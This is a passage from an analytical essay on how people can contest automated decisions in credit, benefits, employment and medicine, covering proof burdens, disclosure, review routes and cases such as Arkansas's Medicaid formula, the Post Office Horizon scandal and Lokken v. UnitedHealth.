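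The paper supports this with a proof that deciding on more evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models are as accurate as their data allow. The proof holds for a threshold of 50 percent but not for thresholds in general. Take 200 applicants, each with an 81 percent chance of repaying. A bank with a threshold of 80 percent approves them all and is wrong about the 38 who default. A new fact then divides them into 100 people with a 79 percent chance and 100 with an 83 percent chance. The bank refuses the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 17 of whom default. It is now wrong about 96 people. The bank still loses slightly less money, because a threshold of 80 percent implies that one default costs as much as refusing four good loans. But the extra evidence has led it to refuse more people who would have repaid. Lena is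 in a better position because she can choose which facts to submit.

### Who builds the set of models

The estimate of 0.34 depends on which 100 models the bank trains. Perhaps 34 approve Lena when the models differ in type, settings and random starting numbers, but if only the starting numbers differ, perhaps four do and the estimate falls to 0.04. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random from all the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's data. That would stop a bank from tailoring the set to one applicant, but the bank could still choose a narrow range of models for everyone.

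The bank can also deny that the models are equally good. The calculation does not apply if the bank has a sound reason to prefer the model it used, and most banks will say they have one. An outside auditor could choose the range of models and test that claim, but would need the bank's training data. The researchers assume that both sides want a correct decision. They do not say who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict, as they usually do in a dispute over a refusal.

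The assumptions also conflict. Lena accepts her data as correct and questions the model when she uses the multiplicity calculation, but she accepts the model and questions the data when she argues that her data are incorrect. She can use both arguments, but the bank may be unconvinced if she calls its model unreliable and then relies on that model's result for her corrected file.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of this evidence. Their claim is strongest for the data themselves, which Article 15 expressly lets people see, and fairly strong for additional facts, because Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view. The CJEU has suggested that a company might tell someone how different data would have changed the result, which lends some support to testing alternative inputs. The claim is weakest for multiplicity, where the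 researchers rely on the regulation's preamble, which mentions minimising errors but is not binding by itself. Training 100 models would also cost the bank money, especially if each had to meet the same fairness requirements as the first.

### Enough for a review or enough to overturn

Huang and Grote require less evidence because they are asking when a decision should be reviewed, and for that a serious possibility of error is enough. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly have in mind the evidence needed to justify reversing a decision. This difference accounts for much of the apparent disagreement over explanations. If an applicant was refused a loan but would have been approved had she asked for 38 more, that does not prove the refusal was wrong, but it is a good reason to review the decision.

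| Evidence | Enough for a review? | Enough to overturn? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that conflicts with sound common sense | Usually | No, because the error may be in a neighbouring case |
| Disagreement among equally good models | Yes, if many disagree | Seldom by itself |
| An incorrect entry in the file | Yes | Yes, if correcting it changes the result |
| A relevant fact the model did not use | Yes | Only if the deployer accepts that it outweighs the rest |

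Counterfactuals are more useful for contesting discrimination, a case that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant rejected by a model. The model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The second counterfactual gives him grounds to contest the decision, even if the first involves a smaller change, because his race should not have affected the result.

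Kenji has to receive the right counterfactual, however, and there may be very many. A model might reject a woman who is not white and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different. With two suspect features there are three combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. The deployer can choose to disclose only the counterfactuals that suit it, which Huang and Grote, borrowing a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call explanation hacking. Kenji's employer could truthfully tell him about the missing year of experience and leave out his race. Requiring the deployer to give the main reason would not solve this, because race can change the outcome without being the main reason.

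Even the right counterfactual is sometimes not enough to show that a decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, a real applicant for low-skilled service jobs, had bipolar disorder and did badly on personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work. A counterfactual reveals a clerical error like the one in Aisha's mortgage application only if it happens to involve the incorrect figure. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply ask her to confirm her record, which is cheaper and more reliable.

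For other cases they propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have tested whether a better test result would have changed the outcome, and then whether a different race would have, without relying on examples the employer chose. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs, mainly to see whether a correction changes the result. One query may be enough for that, but a search for unknown grounds could take hundreds.

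The limit exists because people with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But it might also block the query that would have exposed the problem, and a group of applicants could evade it by pooling their results. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her daily life except which part of it is causing the pain. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help, which would make the scheme considerably more expensive. They acknowledge other drawbacks, including the risks that business secrets will be exposed and that well-placed people will learn to game the model, and do not settle what level of drawbacks is acceptable. The applicant also has to trust that the deployer is letting her query the same model that decided her case.

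### The Arkansas home care algorithm

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people could receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Assessors had previously set the hours at their discretion. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how the change cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The formula used about 60 items from a long questionnaire. For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

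Claimants had almost nothing they could use to contest the cuts. When they asked about them, nurses blamed the computer. Senior officials later testified that they did not understand the algorithm either, according to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people facing cuts. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural faults.

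The first error came to light by chance, at a federal trial in October 2016. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, was questioning Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads the group that designed the system. To find out what had triggered the cuts, De Liban asked whether Fries could work out a person's category from her assessment. Fries did this for Ethel Jacobs, the claimant. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours. The software's supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes.

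In a second error, the supplier had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Accounts differ on how the errors were found. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) attributes the discovery of both to a careful examination of the code and technical documents during litigation, while The Markup (2020) credits the claimants' advocates. In Lecher's account of the courtroom, the diabetes error emerged when somebody who knew the method repeated the calculation. His account seems to place the discovery of the cerebral palsy error later, after the state had reintroduced the algorithm, so a review of the code may have found that one. In all three accounts, the errors came to light only because people had sued.

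The supplier's president accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was a mistake, but said the company had believed it was using the right version for diabetes, which New York also used. Fries called the choice between versions marginal, although his report to the state found that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19 percent of beneficiaries. This looks rather like predictive multiplicity, since two versions in accepted use gave many people different amounts of care.

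The cerebral palsy error does not fit any of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. A claimant's data could be correct and complete, and the intended method sound, but she would still get the wrong hours because the software did not carry out that method. Repeating the calculation independently is the natural way to prove such an error, and for Jacobs it was enough to overturn the decision. A query might have raised suspicion sooner. If a claimant with diabetes had asked how many hours she would get without it and been given the same number, she would have had a reason to ask for a review. The matching number would not have been proof, because her other conditions might have put her in the same category anyway.

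Some officials suggested in emails that people who had not appealed against cuts caused by the cerebral palsy error had given up their right to appeal. De Liban asked how claimants could have found a fault in the software that the department had missed. Another official thought compensating the people affected "feels like the right thing to do".

The courts ruled against Arkansas because of inadequate notice, not because of the error. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on inadequate notice but rejected her claim about a lack of ascertainable standards. Seven other claimants sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The Arkansas Department of Human Services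 reports that in May 2018 the state court barred it from using the formula until it properly adopted the rule, because its public notice had not explained the change. A claimant who cannot prove that a calculation is wrong may therefore still win by showing that the authority introduced it improperly.

Finding the evidence was expensive. The federal judge ordered the state to pay $8,007.30 for taking pretrial testimony and half of the $151,560 Legal Aid had requested in fees (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*). Few people could afford that much to find out why their care had been cut. Disputes over the programme continued after the formula ended, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a case about other cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

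### What a patient could show

A refused borrower can never show that she would have repaid the loan, but a patient's illness often becomes apparent. If software marks a scan as clear and a biopsy finds cancer eight months later, the patient has good reason to suspect that the software missed it, and that suspicion is enough to start a complaint about a medical device.

A cancer diagnosis after software found nothing on a scan does not prove that the software was at fault. The tumour may have been too small to see, or may not have been there yet. Even if it was visible, software that finds 90 cancers in every 100 will miss ten while working as its developer said it would. The patient needs the original scan reviewed by radiologists who do not know about the later diagnosis, and who can judge whether the tumour was visible. Running the same version of the software on the same images can help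 to locate the fault. If it now flags the tumour, something probably went wrong when the scan was first processed, such as the hospital sending an incomplete set of images. If it misses the tumour again, the model is the likelier cause. If a newer version finds the tumour, that is weaker evidence of a fault, because the newer version may simply be better.

Evidence similar to what could help Lena can also exist when software reads a medical scan. A second product might give a different result, though the two may be set to different levels of caution. The hospital may have attached the scan to the wrong patient's record, or used a type of scanner that the developer never tested the software on. Or the patient may have told her doctor about a lump that the software could not take into account.

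Evidence that the pattern behind a prediction does not apply to someone can easily mislead, as a medical example from Huang and Grote shows. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets can cause iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron. He argues that the pattern does not apply to him and that he is therefore probably among the 5 percent of people the model gets wrong. This argument should be enough to get him a review. But thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so his risk may be high after all, though not because of his diet.

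Yaojun at least knows his diagnosis and what the model predicted. A patient whose scan the software misread can usually get the images and her later test results. But to rerun the software on those images, she would also need the version and settings the hospital used that day, and she is unlikely to have either.

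## Who must prove the error and who holds the records

A patient may know which records would show why software misread her scan and still lose her case because the hospital or developer has them. Her chances depend on three sets of rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Access rules determine what she can make the other side hand over, and when. A low standard of proof is little use to her if she has no documents, and full disclosure may not help if she has to prove a fault that only the developer's engineers could find.

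### The rules in the four legal systems

Under the GDPR, a deployer must be able to show that it followed the regulation's principles, including the requirement that data be accurate. But the regulation does not specify who must prove that a contested decision was wrong, or to what standard, so national courts apply their own rules. German civil judges ordinarily must be firmly convinced that a claim is true, while Irish judges need only find it more likely true than not.

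An American borrower who sues a lender must show that it broke the law, not merely that it misjudged her. Errors in credit reports are easier to contest. A credit reporting agency that receives a dispute must investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct any item it cannot verify, so a gap in the records counts against the agency.

In administrative law, a person claiming a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies, while an authority that alleges fraud or demands money back usually has to prove its case. Software can in practice shift the authority's burden onto the individual without any change in the law. Michigan's agency treated silence as an admission, and under Australia's Robodebt scheme, benefit recipients had to disprove debts that the government had only estimated.

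A medical device complaint requires only a suspicion, and the manufacturer investigates it. But a patient who wants compensation has traditionally had to prove that the device was defective and that the defect injured her.

| Legal system | Who must prove what | Standard | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | The deployer, that it complied; the person, any damage she wants compensation for | National rules | On request, without suing |
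| US credit law | The borrower, that the lender broke the law | More likely than not | Reasons and credit report; the rest usually only after suing |
| Administrative law | Usually the claimant for entitlement, the authority for fraud or debt | Usually more likely than not | Often the case file; more by court order |
| Medical devices | Nobody for a complaint; the patient for compensation | Suspicion for a complaint; national civil standard for compensation | Her medical records; the manufacturer's files usually only after suing |

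Records can also disappear before anyone asks for them. American lenders must keep a consumer's application and the information they used to assess it for 25 months after notifying her of the decision, but she has five years to sue. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. A patient whose cancer appears a year after a system assessed her may find that the logs have been deleted.

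### The Post Office Horizon cases

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case to the highest standard in the law, but this did not protect the people who ran Britain's post offices. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed less money than a branch should have had, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Hundreds of people were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and controlled the evidence.

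Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, advised that it was unnecessary. Courts then presumed that a computer was working, so a defendant had to find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable. As Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, a presumption leads to miscarriages of justice if what it presumes is unrealistic, or if it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it.

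Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, could not realistically rebut it. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her 2010 trial. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not, but nobody told the defence. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

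Defendants in civil cases could also have to prove the error. Civil procedure had dropped its own version of the old requirement in 1995, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no presumption replaced it. Even so, Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, lost when the Post Office sued him for a shortfall of about £25,000. The judge held that because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to show they were wrong. Castleton represented himself, and the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

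The evidence emerged when 555 claimants sued together and could pay for experts. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss.

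The Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* says the punishment of hundreds of subpostmasters showed that the Law Commission was wrong to expect the new regime to work fairly. Mayer Brown put the total at more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. In May 2024, Parliament quashed by statute most of the convictions that remained in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

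Even software that nearly always works can be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach court. Suppose in a network of 10,000 branches, 100 subpostmasters steal in a year and the software creates a false shortfall at another 100. The software is correct for 99 percent of branches, but half of the shortfalls it shows are false. A court that sees only the branches with shortfalls learns little from the software's overall reliability.

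The British government accepted that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits, and in January 2025 it called for evidence on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Probable Futures, a research project, responded that developers and the prosecution should have to prove that a system is reliable. The call has closed, but the presumption appears to remain in force. A full return to the old rule would burden prosecutors, who would need to certify every phone and till. A narrower rule, which would have helped Misra, could require the party relying on the software to disclose known faults, error logs and recent changes before the presumption applies.

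### The Houston teachers' scores

Houston teachers who could not prove that their performance scores were wrong succeeded by arguing that they had no fair chance to find out. The school district rated teachers partly by a score that estimated how much each had added to pupils' test results. SAS, a software company that was also a defendant in the Michigan litigation, calculated the scores and kept its method as a trade secret. The district used the scores to help decide whose contracts to end, but did not check them.

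The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. Their expert had limited access to the software during the case but could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected some of their claims but let the due process claim go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure the district had calculated their scores correctly. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct an error it found, because changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and might change everybody else's score.

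The judge let SAS keep its method secret. He reasoned that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the public body's policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards legal fees. This approach avoids the problem of proving an error, but it applies only to public bodies that threaten something the constitution protects, such as a teacher's contractual right to a job. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software has no such claim.

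### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

People who sue a private company in the United States can use discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant material. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny cover for care after hospital treatment. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The main surviving claim is for breach of contract, based on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

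The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) divides the burden of proof during discovery. The party asking for documents must first show that they are relevant, and the party resisting must then show that they are irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its intended benefits, the names of its developers, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, incentives for care coordinators, and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth.

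The company had argued that nothing from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, was relevant. The judge disagreed because a change in practice can be evidence of what the software did. She cited a US Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change.

But the company does not have to disclose the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims. That is reasonable if the question is who made the decision, since emails and training manuals may show this better than code. The ruling would be a serious obstacle for a patient trying to prove that the algorithm had underestimated how long she needed care. The records a court will order a company to disclose therefore depend on the legal claim, which lawyers have to choose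 before seeing them.

The patients sued in 2023, and getting even these documents has been slow. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the companies needed 30 more days to produce tens of thousands of documents, and the court granted another short extension in May. In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The disclosure orders do not decide whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement.

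### Access requests as a way of gathering evidence

European courts outside the common law countries seldom order disclosure as broad as in *Lokken*, so people have instead used the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR. An access request is free and does not require a lawsuit. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that workers had used such requests as a "de facto discovery tool", and that access was one of the few GDPR rights that were well enforced in the workplace. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment was entitled to a free first copy of his records, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

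A request for personal data can still be abusive. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release of 19 March, summarises the case of a man in Austria who signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he did this to many companies and then demanded compensation, and the man claimed at least 1,000 euros. The court held that a company can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it to artificially create the conditions for a claim, and not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. The person has to prove actual damage, and gets nothing if his own conduct was its main cause.

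This leaves most affected people in a fairly strong position. A refused borrower did not deliberately cause her refusal, and checking how the lender used her data is a purpose the court expressly recognised. The company must prove any abuse.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would go further by letting companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone exploits GDPR rights "for purposes other than data protection". BDA, the German employers' federation, argues in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) that a clearer right would prevent abuse and relieve smaller firms. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, EU data protection regulators also wanted clarity but thought the test should be abusive intention, which would be closer to Brillen Rottler. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that a company cannot know someone's true motive, and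 that people could state an acceptable one. People who honestly write that they are preparing a claim would be the most likely to lose under such a rule.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a November 2026 study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They examined how four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola, might have gone under the proposed rules. They concluded that the companies would have had more grounds to refuse the drivers' requests, and that workers might have had to make narrower requests or go to court to get their data. The study is a legal prediction by an institute that represents workers' interests, and courts might read the new wording narrowly. But even if a judge eventually orders disclosure, delay alone could defeat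 the claim of a driver who has lost her income.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. People injured by a product must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps them in several ways, including by making evidence easier to get.

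If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

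Another presumption, which may matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For the patient with the missed tumour, a blind review by radiologists could make her claim plausible, and she could then obtain the software's version and test results through disclosure. She might still lose, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and software that misses ten cancers in every hundred may meet that standard. The new rules may also not apply, since most software now in hospitals reached the market before the cut-off, although a substantial modification can bring an older product under them.

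The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, so it will not help someone refused a loan or a job. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order disclosure and presume causation in some of these cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

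Each member state must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, claimants there would have to rely on its old law, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Judges must still interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Errors that appear only in group statistics

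Some errors cannot be proved from one person's file, however complete it is. No subpostmaster could see from her own accounts that the annual number of convictions had risen about sevenfold. Suppose a lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, and its model estimates 75 percent for people with a gap in their employment. Under an earlier, looser policy, the lender accepted 1,000 such people, and 850 of them repaid. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model is wrong about the group. But any one refused applicant might have been among the 15 percent who default, and she cannot see those 1,000 borrowers' files.

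If most people with employment gaps are women, the model's mistake also has an unequal effect on women, even though the model does not use sex. Until this year, American credit rules covered this situation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that under the regulation's "effects test", people could challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender then needed a legitimate business purpose that it could not reasonably achieve by less unequal means. Claimants did not have to show intent to discriminate.

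The CFPB removed the effects test, which covered disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses postcodes to exclude Black applicants or scores women lower because they are women. But any evidence of intent is in the lender's emails and design documents, and a model trained on old lending data can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

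State laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, may still allow claims based on discriminatory effects (Cooley). Judges also ultimately decide what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. One challenge to the new rule was already pending in the District of Columbia (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*) when two organisations filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if these challenges succeeded, access to data would be a problem. Mortgage lenders publish data on applicants' race and sex, but federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about either for other consumer loans, so researchers must estimate race from names and addresses.

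Group evidence can also help an individual directly. The CJEU held in 2015 that if a series of pacemakers has an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the series as defective without proof that a particular one has failed.

### The deployers' case for withholding records

Deployers have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure, since a model may have cost millions to build and a rival could use the lawsuit to copy it. That is a good reason not to publish the model, but a weak reason to stop a judge or an independent expert from examining it in confidence, as EU law already allows after the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A company that wants complete secrecy can also avoid using the model for decisions it may have to justify.

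Cost is a stronger objection. UnitedHealth told the court that identifying everyone involved in its coverage notices would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. A small firm could spend more on answering one broad request than the disputed decision was worth. The Commission estimates that the Digital Omnibus could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure is for the whole package, not access requests alone. Much of the expense in *Lokken* comes from searching years of documents. A deployer that saved the inputs, output, threshold and software version at the time of each decision could answer many individual complaints much more cheaply, though not a class action about its motives.

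Deployers also fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. In credit this is often harmless, because someone who pays off a card to improve her score has also become a safer borrower. It is a serious concern in fraud detection, where criminals could learn which patterns to avoid. But a person accused of fraud has a particularly strong claim to see the evidence, and the records about her own case reveal much less than the full set of rules. An independent expert could also rerun the decision and tell the court whether the recorded data produce the recorded result. This expert would need everything the software used, because the teachers' expert in Houston had only partial access and could not rerun the decision.

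## Review by a person and appeal to an outside body

An expert's finding or a corrected file can change a decision only if someone with power over that decision considers it. Review means reconsidering a decision with the possibility of changing it. The reviewer may work for the deployer or for an outside body such as a tribunal. "Appeal" often means taking a challenge to an outside body, but American insurers also use the word for their own internal reviews.

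### What makes a review more than a repetition

A bank that reruns the same model on the same data will normally get the same refusal. An employee who reads the refusal and signs it adds very little. A review is worth having if the reviewer can change the result, sees the whole file, has time to study it, has no stake in the first decision and will consider new facts.

Reviewers may need more than formal authority to override the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding it should not harm a reviewer's career, which is hard to achieve if managers judge staff by how many files they close. It also recommends training reviewers on cases in which the software is known to be wrong.

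The time a reviewer has for each case is easy to overlook because no rule book covers it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. These were first decisions, but an appeal reviewer with the same workload could not examine cases any more carefully.

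New facts matter because a reviewer who sees only the original file can find only the mistakes that are visible in it. Lena, the invented applicant with a new job contract, needs a reviewer who will read it. Abiri calls the aim a credible second look, and wants published timelines and access for reviewers.

A tribunal is more independent than a reviewer inside the organisation that made the decision, but the internal reviewer can correct a mistyped income in five minutes. Many systems therefore start with an internal review and let people appeal to an outside body if that fails, although some people give up after the first refusal.

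### Review in the four legal systems

When someone asks for human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU regulators' guidelines call for a reviewer who can change the decision and thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything she adds. The company normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and it does not have to use an independent reviewer. If an employee upholds a loan refusal, for example, she can complain to a data protection authority for free or go to court, but the authority supervises the use of data and does not decide who should get a loan.

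An American who disputes an entry in her credit report starts with the credit bureau. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. In 2012 the CFPB found that the three largest bureaus resolved only about 15 percent of disputed items themselves. They sent the rest to the firms that had supplied the data, mostly as short codes and generally without the consumer's documents, so the firm accused of the mistake was often the one that checked it. A successful dispute corrects the report but doesn't require any lender to reconsider a loan.

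Administrative law offers the most complete review. A British benefit claimant normally has a month to ask the department to reconsider, and then another month to appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can hear the claimant in person and replace the department's decision with its own. The claimant can bring new evidence, but only about their circumstances at the time of the decision.

A patient has no equivalent right when software misreads her scan. She can ask for a second opinion or complain to the hospital, but device law does not entitle her to a new reading. In England, Martha's Rule lets hospital patients and their families ask a different clinical team for an urgent review if the patient is getting worse, but it does not help someone sent home with a clear scan. An American patient can appeal if her insurer refuses to pay for a scan, but has no such right if software misreads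 it.

| Route | Power to change the result | Independence | Time allowed | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention under Article 22(3) | Yes | Not required | Normally one month | Yes |
| US credit report dispute | Over the entry, not the loan | Little, as the data supplier often does the checking | 30 to 45 days | Yes |
| Reconsideration of a UK benefit | Yes | A different official in the same department | No fixed limit for the department | Yes |
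| UK benefits tribunal | Yes | Yes | Often months | Yes, about circumstances at the time of the decision |
| Misread medical scan | No right to a review | – | – | – |

### Whether reviewers correct the software

All these routes depend on people noticing when software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

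*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the software's wrong one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. If a deployer lets reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it, it should expect them to confirm too many refusals.

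Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found weaker evidence or none. This difference in participants may explain part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the mammography result, because those participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

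For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The last group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that replacing software with a senior colleague's opinion would not by itself make reviewers more sceptical.

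*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined real decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could not see the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

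Reviewers may defer less to software if they have to think before seeing its answer, or have to ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found less blind acceptance than with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a deployer that asks its reviewers which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

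These studies concern first decisions more than appeals. Someone reviewing an appeal knows that the affected person objects and may have new evidence, which should make errors easier to spot. But the reviewer also knows that the organisation has already decided against that person.

### How often people appeal and win

The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. These plans often require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the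 refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The success rate varied by insurer, from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures for the largest insurers in 2025. It also includes Medicaid plans and the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces.

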